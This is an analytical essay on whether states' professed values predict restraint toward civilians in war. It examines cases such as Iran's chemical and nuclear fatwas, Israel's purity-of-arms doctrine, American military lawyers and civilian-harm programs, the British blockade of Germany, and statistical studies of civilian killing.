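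On the most favorable reading, Iran suffered years of gas attacks without ever retaliating in kind, which few states would have managed. The obvious rival explanation is that it had no chemical weapons for most of the war. In 1998 Iran told other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that it had developed a limited capability late in the war to deter Iraq, and had ended the program after the ceasefire. Its abstention counts as restraint only for the period when it had that capability. The admission also suggests that the religious ruling, whatever it said about use, did not stop Iran from preparing to make the weapons.

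The ruling may have constrained Iran's use of one type of weapon, but Iran's other conduct gives little reason to think religion restrained it more generally. Iran fired missiles at Baghdad and other Iraqi cities in reply to Iraqi attacks on its own cities. In 1988, the authorities executed several thousand political prisoners on the orders of Khomeini, the same religious authority behind the ruling.

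It is harder to tell whether Khamenei's fatwa against nuclear weapons restrained Iran. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued later. The main effort stopped at about the time Khamenei began to speak against such weapons, which is consistent with the fatwa having had an effect. But the United States had also just invaded Iraq, citing weapons of mass destruction, and American intelligence agencies later attributed the halt to international pressure.

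Michael Eisenstadt and Mehdi Khalaji argue in *Nuclear Fatwa* (2011) that a religious ruling of this kind can change with circumstances. Khomeini ruled in 1988 that the Islamic state could suspend even basic religious duties, such as the pilgrimage to Mecca, if its interests required it. In 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran would have to change its nuclear doctrine if its existence were threatened. Finland also cited its security when it left the landmine treaty, but it had to give notice first, which a change to a religious ruling does not require.

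### Israel's "purity of arms"

"Purity of arms" is the Israeli doctrine that soldiers must keep their humanity in combat, use force only as far as the mission requires, and not harm noncombatants or prisoners. It goes back to the Jewish militias of the 1930s, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) wrote it into their code of ethics in 1994.

In the Arab revolt of 1936–39, the Haganah, the main Jewish militia, adopted a policy of restraint and mostly refused to take revenge on Arab civilians, while the smaller Irgun planted bombs in Arab markets. Both groups faced the same enemy, so their principles may well account for some of the difference. But the Haganah also wanted British cooperation and arms, and reprisals would have put both at risk. Not every Jewish fighter outside the Irgun showed restraint, either. MacDonald describes the "special night squads" of British officers and Jewish fighters,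 which became known for killing in cold blood.

The 1948 war was a much harder test. Irgun and Lehi fighters massacred more than a hundred villagers at Deir Yassin, and the Jewish leadership condemned the killings. Three months later the IDF expelled tens of thousands of Arabs from Lydda and Ramle. Israel's defenders reply that the new state was fighting for survival and that Arab forces also massacred and expelled Jews. Downes treats the war as a case of ethnic cleansing, and his annexation theory offers a rival explanation for it.

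Israeli courts have sometimes enforced the doctrine. In October 1956, border police shot dead almost fifty Arab citizens of Israel at Kafr Qasim. Most of the victims were returning from work and didn't know the curfew had changed. A military court convicted eight of the police and held that soldiers must refuse a manifestly illegal order. The ruling became part of Israeli military training, but the authorities reduced the sentences and all eight men were free within a few years.

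Two air strikes in Gaza show how much the doctrine's influence could vary. In July 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and killed more than a dozen civilians, many of them children. In September 2003 Israel learned that most of Hamas's leaders were meeting in one house. After a long argument about the families living nearby, it used a much smaller bomb, and the leaders escaped. Israel had the means to kill them and gave up a rare opportunity, so this is better evidence of restraint than most of the cases here. The outcry over the Shehadeh strike probably contributed to the decision, but critics of that strike could appeal to the doctrine as a standard.

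Israel's overall record before 2023 is difficult to score. The *Appendix* codes Israel as having victimized civilians in both Palestinian uprisings (1987 to 1993 and from 2000), but not as having committed mass killing in either. A United Nations inquiry counted 2,251 Palestinians killed in the 2014 Gaza war, including 1,462 civilians. Israel counted 2,125 dead and identified 761 as civilians and 936 as fighters. Hamas fought from populated areas. The IDF often telephoned residents before it struck, and its defenders cite these calls as proof of care. The death tolls alone can't show whether that care was enough.

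Israeli thinkers also disagree about whom the doctrine covers. Asa Kasher, a philosopher who helped write the IDF's code, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued in 2005 that when a state fights terrorists in territory it does not control, it should put its own soldiers' lives ahead of the lives of civilians there. Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that Israel should take the same care among enemy civilians as it would if they were Israelis. Both sides could claim to uphold purity of arms, so an outsider who knew only that Israel professed the doctrine could not have predicted which rule its pilots would follow in later wars, including the one that began in Gaza in 2023.

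## Do military lawyers, legal traditions and civilian-protection rules restrain armed forces?

A doctrine like purity of arms restrains an army only if someone applies it to specific decisions, such as whether to strike a particular house. In many armed forces, lawyers and specialist staff do much of this, and governments often cite them when arguing that their side can be trusted. The term "legal culture" covers three different things: a country's legal tradition, the advice that lawyers give commanders, and standing rules for preventing and investigating civilian harm. A legal tradition can last for centuries, but a new defense minister can replace the lawyers or close the office that tracks civilian deaths.

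### Common law and civil law

Judges in common-law countries, such as Britain and most of its former colonies, rely heavily on earlier court decisions, while judges in civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, rely mainly on written codes. Mitchell, Ring and Spellman (2013), in *Domestic legal traditions and states’ human rights practices*, compared states between 1976 and 2006 and found that common-law states had better human rights practices on average than states with other legal systems. They argue that adversarial trials and binding precedents make judges more independent and protect individuals better. The result held when they controlled for the quality of the legal system, economic growth, regime type, population, military rule and involvement in war.

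This finding is only weak evidence about conduct in war. Controlling for involvement in war makes the comparison between states fairer, but it doesn't test how they treated enemy civilians. Measures of human rights practice mostly record what a government does to people under its own control, such as torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Independent judges can help those people if their cases reach a court, but cases brought by families bombed abroad rarely get that far.

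A common-law tradition also doesn't guarantee foreign victims a hearing. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, and its owners sued. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 because it considered the choice of target a political question. German courts, which belong to the civil-law tradition, heard claims from relatives of Afghans killed near Kunduz in a 2009 air strike that a German colonel had ordered, although the relatives lost.

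Most common-law countries were once British colonies, so it is hard to separate the effects of their legal tradition from those of everything else Britain left behind. British officers traced their doctrine of minimum force to the common law, but made exceptions for the colonies. Legal traditions also change too slowly to explain why one country fights differently in different wars, as the United States did in Vietnam and Iraq.

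### How a lawyer enters a targeting decision

Lawyers' role did change between those two wars. Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. The United States never ratified it, but in 1974, after American soldiers had massacred hundreds of villagers at My Lai, the Pentagon set up a program to teach and enforce the laws of war. Military lawyers, called judge advocates, gradually moved from courts-martial into operations rooms.

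Military lawyers start work before anyone proposes a target. They help write the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire. In some wars, these rules also require more senior approval for any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians.

Suppose analysts propose bombing a house that they think a militia uses as its headquarters. A lawyer assesses whether the evidence shows that the house is a military objective. Staff check it against the no-strike list, which names places such as schools and hospitals. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it would kill, given the blast, the building and the time of day. The lawyer then advises whether that number would be excessive, and whether a smaller bomb or a different hour would reduce it.

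The commander makes the decision. A lawyer can object but cannot veto it, though a commander who ignores the objection takes a legal risk. When a target appears suddenly, the same people may have to do all of this in minutes while watching live video. If the strike goes wrong, lawyers also advise on the investigation.

Legal review depends on accurate facts, because a lawyer who applies the law correctly to a false description of a target can still approve the wrong strike. In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, including seven children, because the strike team had mistaken him for a terrorist. An Air Force review found serious errors but no violation of the laws of war. In 2015 an American gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in northern Afghanistan for over an hour and killed 42 people. According to ProPublica, an American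 investigative news organization, the military's investigation found that human and system errors had led the team to mistake the building for a Taliban target.

### Did American forces become more restrained?

Colin Kahl, a political scientist who later became the Pentagon's policy chief, argued in *In the Crossfire or the Crosshairs?* (2007) that American forces in Iraq did more to spare civilians than critics believed, and that they improved during the war by responding to real and apparent violations. He attributed this to the military's culture, arguing that since Vietnam the armed forces had absorbed the norm that civilians are not to be targeted.

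After adjusting for population and the length of each war, Kahl calculated that American action and crossfire in Iraq up to the end of 2006 killed civilians at between a seventeenth and a thirtieth of the rate of bombing and shelling alone in South Vietnam. He also reports that, even on the lowest estimate of civilian deaths, Russia's wars in Chechnya were 100 to 175 times as deadly to civilians as American operations in Iraq.

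The comparison with Vietnam is useful because the same democracy, with the same legal tradition, fought insurgents in both wars. But Kahl did not adjust for the amount of fighting, and by his own figures almost 750,000 North Vietnamese and Vietcong fighters died, far more than the number of insurgents who died in Iraq. The data also differ, because his figure for Vietnam is extrapolated from hospital records, while his figures for Iraq draw on Iraq Body Count, which relies heavily on press reports and so misses unreported deaths.

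Better weapons also explain some, but not all, of the improvement. In Vietnam, American forces declared "free fire zones" in which they could shoot anyone not wearing a South Vietnamese uniform. These zones were a matter of policy rather than weapons technology, so the lack of a similar policy in Iraq is better evidence for Kahl's argument than the death rates are.

It is less clear that individual soldiers had absorbed the norm. In a 2006 US Army survey of American forces in Iraq, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. If American forces were nonetheless fairly restrained, that was probably due more to orders and supervision than to personal belief.

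Kahl also found that American operations had probably killed more Iraqi civilians than was militarily necessary. He attributes this to an "annihilation-restraint paradox" in American military culture, a commitment to using overwhelming force within the law. An army with this culture can follow its lawyers' advice and still kill many people.

### Law as a license

Dill (2015), in *Legitimate Targets?*, asks why people around the world condemned the harm American air strikes did to civilians even though, by 2003, the strikes were subject to more legal review than ever before. The United States may have broken the law when it was convenient, or the law may permit much of what people object to. Andresen (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, defends the second explanation. He argues that the law was never designed for states that fight mainly from the air against enemies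 who live among civilians, and that the diplomats who negotiated the Additional Protocols repeatedly acknowledged this.

Janina Dill compared American air campaigns between 1965 and 2003 to find out whether the laws of war changed what the United States bombed, beyond what its interests and moral beliefs would have led it to do anyway. She also asked whether any change was for the better. Planners largely ignored the laws of war when they bombed North Vietnam. Legal considerations influenced the 1991 war against Iraq, and lawyers reviewed the 2003 campaign thoroughly.

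Dill's answer depends on a distinction between two ways of choosing targets. Under the "logic of sufficiency", an attacker hits only things closely connected to the fighting between the two armies. Under the "logic of efficiency", it may hit anything that advances its political goals. If a power station supplies a city, for example, sufficiency allows an attack only if enemy forces depend on the station to fight. Efficiency also allows an attack on the grounds that a blackout might push the government to surrender sooner. In Dill's reading, the law prescribes sufficiency, but as the United States consulted the law more, its targeting came to follow efficiency.

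This could happen because, as Dill points out, part of a rule's meaning is settled only when someone interprets it, and the interpreter's interests and beliefs affect the result. American lawyers could sincerely apply the phrase "definite military advantage" and still include targets that lawyers elsewhere would exclude. But American war aims also changed. In 2003 the United States wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, which made political targets more attractive regardless of what the lawyers advised.

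In *The War Lawyers* (2020), which draws on interviews with American and Israeli military lawyers, the geographer Craig Jones argues that these lawyers help to make strikes possible as well as checking them. In his account, they advise commanders on how to carry out an attack legally, and their approval makes it easier to defend afterwards. Israeli military lawyers, for example, worked out a legal basis for killing suspected Palestinian militants after the second uprising began in 2000. Daniel Reisner, who had led their international law department, told the newspaper *Haaretz* in 2009 that "international law progresses through violations".

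A rule that requires senior approval for high-casualty strikes can also end up permitting them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had to approve any air strike that planners thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. *The New York Times* reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved them all. His review seems to have been a formality, though commanders may have dropped other strikes that they expected him or their own lawyers to reject. Nobody keeps statistics on strikes that officers decided not to propose, so a count of approvals will tend to understate how much lawyers restrain armed forces.

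Military lawyers sometimes resist openly, but a government that dislikes their advice can often get different advice from other lawyers. In early 2003 the top lawyers of the American armed services objected in writing to harsh interrogation methods that the Pentagon was considering. Civilian lawyers at the Justice Department had taken a far more permissive view, and the Pentagon mostly relied on their advice.

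Some military lawyers think their own side is too restrained. Dunlap (2007), then deputy judge advocate general of the US Air Force, argued in *The Washington Times* against policies stricter than the law. He wrote that "zero tolerance" for civilian casualties encourages enemies to surround themselves with civilians. The worry is reasonable, since an enemy can exploit any limit it knows about. But if commanders never do more to protect civilians than the law requires, civilians' safety depends on how the attacker's lawyers read words like "excessive" and "feasible".

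Military lawyers may read the law more loosely in a major war. Modirzadeh (2025) describes how American military lawyers preparing for large-scale combat are trying to narrow the law's reach, putting speed and commanders' discretion ahead of outside scrutiny and extensive protection for civilians. They do not reject the law and see their work as clarifying it. The evidence of restraint from Iraq comes from a war in which the United States was far stronger than its enemies. A war against an equal would be more like the wars of attrition in which democracies have killed the most civilians, and these lawyers are preparing to give commanders more freedom in such a war. AI that proposes targets faster than lawyers can study them would add to the pressure to read the law loosely.

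### Training and unit culture

Lawyers are rarely present when a soldier at a checkpoint decides whether to shoot. In *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), the Red Cross examined what influences such decisions, using research on the Australian and Philippine armies and on armed groups in countries such as Mali, Colombia and South Sudan. Its previous study, from 2004, recommended relying on orders and discipline, partly because fighters easily find moral excuses for their actions. The 2018 study concluded that the law has more influence when combined with the values behind it, and that restraint lasts longer when it becomes part of a soldier's identity.

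This is some of the more direct support for the idea that values matter. It also fits a speech Kahl quotes, given by a captain in the 82nd Airborne Division before an assault on the Iraqi town of Samawah in 2003. "Americans don't shoot women and children," he told his paratroopers, adding that the enemy did. He also told them to shoot to kill if their lives were in danger. He was appealing to national identity to teach restraint, but a frightened soldier at a checkpoint could remember either message.

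The Red Cross also found that informal customs, such as hazing and marching songs, can undermine what soldiers learn in class. But in a study published in *The Lancet* in 2011, American soldiers in Iraq reported less mistreatment of civilians after their own leaders taught them battlefield ethics. Violence in Iraq was falling at the time, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

A professed value is more believable if an army spends time teaching it. In 2025 the US Army announced it would make law-of-war training optional to remove "unnecessary distractions", according to The Intercept (2025). Even good training has less influence on air campaigns, where a few planners and commanders make most of the decisions that determine how many civilians die.

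### The American civilian-harm program

Standing rules can influence those planners. In Afghanistan, American and allied leaders had realized by about 2007 that civilian deaths were undermining their mission, according to War on the Rocks, and commanders issued directives to prevent them, which became much stricter in 2009. The United Nations attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, even though the number of American troops roughly tripled over that period. This is good evidence that rules stricter than the law can save lives. The commanders' reasons were largely practical, since they believed each innocent death created new enemies.

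The United States tried to make such efforts permanent. A law for the 2019 fiscal year required the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of policy on civilian casualties. Hunke, who works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, traces the policy's development to the first Trump administration. After the Kabul strike and a *New York Times* investigation of American air strikes, the Biden administration released a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. It set out 11 objectives and 133 actions for the Pentagon to complete by the end of September 2025.

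Under the plan, staff at the regional commands would prepare for attacks by mapping where civilians lived and worked, and would assess reports of harm afterwards. Some of the changes addressed the kind of mistake made in Kabul. The Army restarted a school for "red teams", which challenge a strike team's assumptions, and special operations forces trained people to notice their own biases. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would support the commands, and a shared database would record incidents. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on the program.

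Critics replied that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. The program also had administrative problems. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the program's steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. Officials from 14 parts of the department said they had trouble hiring qualified people. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed more than half of the objectives, but it never fully completed any.

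The cuts began that month. The acting head of policy and the secretary of the Army each sent the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, a proposal to eliminate or greatly reduce the Center. Hegseth also fired the armed services' top lawyers, the judge advocates general, whom he has called "roadblocks". By March, one command had cut most of its civilian-harm staff and functions. The Army stopped paying for the database, which was due to open in October. In May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center to exist.

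The Center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026). ProPublica puts the earlier figure at roughly 30, and former staff told ProPublica that about 90 percent of the whole program was gone. The team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one. The command then refilled "a handful" of posts for the war with Iran.

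Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that Hegseth overruled senior officers who had opposed cuts this deep. He had asked the commands to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the program. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, the smallest of the three, and the other two, responsible for nuclear and cyber operations, asked to keep everything, according to The Advocate's version of the story. The officers' preference gives some support to Kahl's view that the military had absorbed the norm, but it did not decide the outcome.

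The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). The figure excludes everyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Former officials believe that the program would have prevented some deaths, including perhaps those at a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. They may be right, but the death toll would probably have risen even with a full staff, because when the administration made the cuts it also let lower-ranking officers authorize lethal force, widened the categories of people and places they could attack, and ordered far more strikes. In Somalia alone, the number of strikes rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term.

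### What the cuts mean for prediction

The Pentagon spent three years building this program and stopped much of it within weeks. Rebuilding it would take longer than dismantling it did, because the people who understood the work have left and the Pentagon struggled to find them the first time. An ally's assessment of American restraint based on the offices and rules in place at the end of 2024 would have been badly out of date by the following spring.

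Reading American law would not have corrected the mistake, because federal law still requires the Center and a policy on civilian casualties. The Pentagon's policy chief told the inspector general that the department was complying with the law on the Center because it still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that this did not explain how the Center would do the specific work the law requires. Another law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent advice of the armed services' top lawyers. Hegseth fired those lawyers anyway, and their successors know that the law did not prevent it.

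Official assurances were no more reliable. Several of Trump's nominees for senior defense posts expressed support for protecting civilians at their confirmation hearings, then did not stop the cuts. Hegseth, who controlled the Pentagon's budget, had long criticized rules of engagement and defended American troops accused of war crimes. His record was a better guide to what the Pentagon would do than the nominees' assurances or the country's professed respect for law.

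Not everyone who had supported the program resisted later. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Center, told ProPublica that his colleagues had considered Admiral Frank Bradley a model because he investigated mistaken strikes and changed procedures in response. In 2025 Bradley defended a second strike that killed survivors of the first strike on an alleged drug boat. Legal experts say such strikes could violate the laws of war.

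American safeguards had weakened before. Analysts told ProPublica that the Pentagon typically promises reforms after a disaster, and that these lapse as attention fades, until the next disaster. If so, the rules will look most impressive soon after a failure, when an outsider has the least reason to assume they will last. But Rose and Allam report that the backlash over civilian deaths may lead to a partial restoration of the safeguards.

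Other governments could at least see the safeguards disappear. Within about a year and a half of the first cuts, the inspector general had published a detailed account and journalists had reported the staffing figures. According to The Intercept, a former Center official called the report a "whitewash", but few autocracies would have published anything like it. An ally that checked each year how many people did this work, and whether commanders had to listen to them, could have noticed in time to withhold intelligence or the use of its bases.

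## What predicts restraint better than professed values?

Two things have predicted civilian killing better than professed values. One is the kind of war a state is fighting, including how badly it is going and what the state hopes to gain. The other is how much the state depends on outsiders. An ally that can withhold bases or intelligence gives a government a reason to spare civilians, whatever that government believes.

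### Desperation and conquest

Downes explains attacks on civilians by two mechanisms, desperation and conquest, and neither depends on the attacker's form of government. Leaders become desperate when a war is long and losses are heavy. They want to win and to stop losing soldiers, and starving or bombing a population seems to help with both. It might make the enemy give up, and the attacker risks fewer of its own soldiers than in another offensive. If every alternative looks worse, even a small chance of ending the war may be enough to persuade them.

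In a war of conquest, civilians who are loyal to the enemy are an obstacle to annexing their land, because they can help enemy forces during the war and rebel after it. The attacker may therefore kill them or drive them out even while it is winning. In the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, Bulgarian, Greek and Serbian forces burned villages and expelled people from land that their governments meant to keep. A commission of inquiry set up by the Carnegie Endowment found atrocities on all sides.

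Timing helps to tell the two mechanisms apart. Desperate states are likely to target civilians after other methods have failed, while conquerors may start as soon as their troops arrive. Professed values can also matter more for conquest than for desperation. They might well affect whether a government sets out to take its neighbor's land, but any state can become desperate if its war goes badly, including one that was only defending itself.

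### The British blockade of Germany

Downes's case study of desperation is the naval blockade of Germany in the First World War. Britain led the blockade, and it had an elected parliament and a free press. It had also hosted the conference that produced the 1909 Declaration of London, which let navies stop food meant for enemy forces but not food meant for civilians. Britain never ratified the declaration, but in August 1914 it applied a similar rule. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Blockade of Germany*, the British government expressly did not intend to starve German civilians that autumn.

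By the winter, the armies in France were deadlocked. On 4 February 1915 Germany announced that its submarines would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. On 1 March Britain and France announced that they would stop food shipments to Germany as well, and an order of 11 March covered all goods entering or leaving the country. In a passage quoted by CounterPunch (2015), Downes calls the German announcement "an excellent pretext" for cutting off food without offending neutral opinion.

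The sequence fits the desperation theory, since Britain let food through only while it could still hope for a quick victory. Other evidence fits less well. Before 1914, economic pressure was already Britain's main plan for a European war, and Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, called the blockade a "steady cold blooded game" that Britain could keep up indefinitely, which sounds more like patience than desperation. The Allies also continued the blockade after the armistice of November 1918, when Germany had lost. They let in relief supplies from March 1919 and ended the blockade in July, after Germany signed the peace treaty. 1914-1918-online attributes the blockade's last months to the Allies' wish to keep Germany from resuming the war.

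Germany also tried to starve Britain, although its emperor and generals had far more power than their British counterparts. The head of its naval staff argued for the first submarine campaign on the grounds that the land war had failed. After the Battle of the Somme in 1916, a later head of the naval staff proposed sinking every ship bound for Britain, including neutral ones, and predicted hunger and riots within months. Germany began this campaign in February 1917. Both countries had turned to starvation once their armies could not win, despite having quite different political systems.

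Neutral countries restrained both sides for part of the First World War. British newspapers campaigned for a more ruthless blockade, but the Foreign Office controlled the policy and had to keep neutral governments from siding with Germany. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. The German emperor then prohibited attacks on passenger ships. This pressure lasted only while those countries stayed out of the war. After the United States joined in April 1917, it adopted Britain's methods and imposed an almost total trade embargo on the Netherlands, which had been selling food to Germany. By 1918 Dutch food exports to Germany had stopped.

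Historians disagree about how many people the blockade killed. Between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians died of diseases related to hunger. The British official history put the number at more than 750,000, according to Cundy (2015) in *Britain's Hunger Blockade of Germany, 1914-1919*. But food was also short because two-thirds of the men who worked on German farms had joined the army, price limits led farmers to hoard food, and Germany was at war with many of its main suppliers. According to 1914-1918-online, the blockade and related measures caused less than a quarter of the fall in Germany's food supply. Cox and Morelon (2025), in *Siege and Blockade*, also stress that the effects of blockade varied with how well each country managed its own food.

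If deaths rose in proportion to the lost food, the blockade killed at most about 120,000 to 200,000 people. This estimate is very rough, but it shows how much Britain's place in a dataset of civilian killing can depend on one judgment about causes. A lower figure would not be evidence of restraint, because Britain meant to cut off Germany's food and had no control over how German farmers used their potatoes.

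### Testing the explanations together

Appel and Prorok tested several explanations at once on 148 belligerents in 80 interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. The outcome variable is the logarithm of the number of civilians each belligerent intentionally killed, so a positive coefficient means more killing.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
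| Regime type | 1.123 | 1.129 | No |
| Treaty status | 0.967 | 1.009 | No |
| European identity | 0.717 | 0.949 | No |
| War aims | 3.160 | 0.806 | Yes |
| Counterinsurgency | 2.973 | 1.211 | Yes |

Regime type, European identity and the belligerent's own membership of treaties that protect civilians are not significant here, although Fazal and Greene had linked European identity to civilian targeting. All three coefficients are positive, so the best estimates do not suggest that democracies or treaty members show more restraint.

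The estimate for regime type is 1.123, with a 95 percent interval of about -1.1 to 3.3 (1.123 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 2.213). Because the outcome is a natural logarithm, raising *e* (about 2.718) to each of these values turns it into a multiple of deaths. In otherwise similar wars, democracies may have killed anywhere from about one third to about 28 times as many civilians as other states. The best single estimate is about three times as many.

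This result doesn't show that democracies show restraint, because the interval includes no difference and extends much further toward extra killing. But it doesn't rule out considerable restraint, since the data are consistent with a democracy killing a third as many civilians as other states would in its place. They are much less consistent with a democracy killing only a tenth as many.

The same calculation gives between 5 and 114 times as many deaths when a state has expansive war aims. Even the most favorable estimate for democracies, a threefold reduction, is smaller than the most cautious estimate for war aims, a fivefold increase. The range for counterinsurgency is about 2 to 210 times, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

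These multiples are only approximate. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers whose data include states that killed nobody usually add a small number, such as one, to every total before taking logarithms. *Logs with zeros* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that the result then depends on the units. Suppose a war causes a state that would have killed nobody to kill 100 people. If researchers count single deaths and add one, the logarithm rises from 0 to about 4.6, which converts to 101 times as many deaths. If they count in hundreds and add one, it rises from 0 to about 0.7, which converts to twice as many.

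Ranking the coefficients in the table is also risky. Appel and Prorok designed the regression to estimate the influence of a belligerent's allies and trade partners, and included the other characteristics as controls. The coefficient on regime type therefore leaves out any restraint that democracies show because they avoid wars of conquest or have law-abiding allies. Reading every coefficient as a separate, comparable effect is a common mistake called the "Table 2 fallacy", which *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces to a 2013 article by the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland. *Reflection on modern methods* points out that estimating the total effect of a different characteristic generally requires a different regression.

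### Allies and trade partners

Appel and Prorok's main argument is that a belligerent is likely to kill fewer civilians if it expects states outside the war to punish it for killing them. States that have ratified treaties against targeting civilians are more likely to object, and those with ties to the belligerent have the means to act. For example, an ally can stop sending weapons, and a trade partner can close its market. Appel and Prorok therefore measured how strongly treaty members were represented among each belligerent's allies and trade partners.

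As treaty members came to dominate a belligerent's alliances, the number of civilians it was expected to kill fell by three-quarters, from 992 to 244. As they came to dominate its trade, the number fell by more than four-fifths, from 1,808 to 330.

On these estimates, a state's conduct depended more on what its partners had signed than on what it had signed itself. This makes sense if treaties work mainly by giving outsiders a reason to complain. Prorok and Appel (2014) had earlier argued in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that third parties can get belligerents to comply if the threat of coercion is strong enough, and that democratic third parties have a special role as enforcers. Democratic values may therefore influence what a state demands of others more than how it fights. The survey evidence supported this, since voters were more willing to condemn a foreign army's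 crimes than to give up their own soldiers' lives.

Israel's siege of West Beirut in 1982 shows how quickly pressure from an ally can work. On 12 August, during some of the heaviest bombing of the siege, President Ronald Reagan telephoned Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to protest, and the bombing stopped that day. The United States was Israel's most important arms supplier. But the siege had already lasted about two months, so an ally that can stop an attack may not do so early.

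Appel and Prorok's measure is probably less useful for predicting restraint in future wars than for explaining it in past ones. In the early twentieth century, states differed widely in how many of their partners had ratified the relevant treaties. Nearly every state has now joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so almost any state's allies will be members, even if that state bombs cities. A forecaster would need to know which allies would cut off weapons or trade, and which ones the belligerent could manage without.

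### Belligerents that need support

Dependence on others also helps explain restraint in civil wars. In *Violence and Restraint in Civil War*, Stanton (2016) recorded whether each side in every civil war from 1989 to 2010 massacred civilians, burned their homes or crops, bombed civilian targets, or expelled people from territory. Forty-nine percent of governments and 41.8 percent of the 103 rebel groups did none of these things. Among governments, 47.1 percent burned homes or crops but only 24.5 percent committed massacres, so counting only deaths would miss much of the harm.

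Stanton argues that belligerents hold back when they need support from a broad public at home or from foreign governments. In her theory, democracy encourages some restraint because elections and checks on the executive make leaders more sensitive to criticism. A government that relies on only one ethnic group or region has less reason for restraint, because it can attack everyone else without losing many supporters. An insecure government has more reason to be careful than a secure one, because it may not survive the loss of foreign backing. On this theory, a stable, powerful democracy has strong reasons for restraint at home but fairly weak ones abroad.

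Two of Stanton's cases show how differently governments can treat civilians they think support a rebellion. In Darfur, Sudanese forces and allied militias massacred civilians and destroyed their villages. Turkey also destroyed villages that it suspected of helping the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), but its forces usually evacuated the people first. They often tortured or mistreated villagers while doing so, though relatively few civilians died. Turkey was trying to join the European Union at the time, which gave it a reason to keep deaths low.

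In Aceh, a province of Indonesia, the army under the dictator Suharto left the bodies of civilians in public places as a warning. After Suharto fell in 1998, the new civilian leaders tried to rein in the army. Democracy may explain the change, but so may insecurity, since the new government badly needed support. The improvement didn't last. In May 2003 Indonesia's elected government declared martial law in Aceh and began a major offensive, during which Human Rights Watch documented killings of civilians. Perhaps by then the government felt secure enough to risk foreign criticism. But unless researchers can measure a government's security separately, they could use it to explain almost any change in conduct.

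Stanton's theory also covers rebels. Attacks on the public put little pressure on an autocrat, so rebels fighting one have more to gain by winning foreign sympathy. The Free Aceh Movement and the two main rebel groups in Darfur mostly avoided large-scale attacks on civilians. Elected governments are sensitive to their citizens' deaths, which can make those citizens a more attractive target. The PKK faced an elected government, and in 1993 it announced a campaign against Turkey's tourist industry and began bombing hotels.

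Foreign support does not always encourage restraint. In 2014 Idean Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood argued that rebels with foreign sponsors abuse civilians more because they no longer depend on local people for food and money. Diplomatic support that a group could lose by committing atrocities gives it a reason for restraint that a steady supply of weapons from an indifferent sponsor does not.

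### States choose their wars and their allies

The findings about third parties have a selection problem much like the one with treaties. States that respect the laws of war may prefer one another as allies, and a government that expects to fight brutally may look for partners who won't object. If this explains the findings, alliances would still help predict a state's conduct, but persuading its allies to sign a treaty would not save lives. Cases in which an old ally ratified a treaty for reasons unrelated to the war would be a better test, because the belligerent did not choose the ally for its respect for the law.

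States also choose many of their wars, and their form of government may affect the choice. The coefficient on war aims implies that expansive aims multiply deaths by about 24. Suppose that any state, democratic or autocratic, kills 100 civilians in an ordinary war and 2,400 in a war of conquest. If 30 percent of autocracies' wars but only 10 percent of democracies' wars were wars of conquest, autocracies would kill an average of 790 civilians per war and democracies 330, even though the two would behave identically in any given war.

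Outsiders usually know a state's regime long before they know which war it will fight. If democracies do start fewer wars of conquest, regime type is a useful early clue, and war aims become the better guide once fighting begins. A state's alliances and trade are also visible in peacetime, though the war may change them, as American entry into the First World War did in 1917. Desperation is the hardest factor to foresee. A German official who read Britain's list of forbidden cargoes in August 1914 could reasonably have expected food for civilians to keep arriving, but it did so for only about seven months.

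## How have states with different professed values used AI to choose targets?

Wars in which AI helped to choose targets are the most direct test of the argument from values, but there have been very few. Israel and the United States used AI decision-support systems to pick thousands of targets, in Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026. Russia and Ukraine have both put AI on some of their drones. China has developed military AI but has not fought a war with it.

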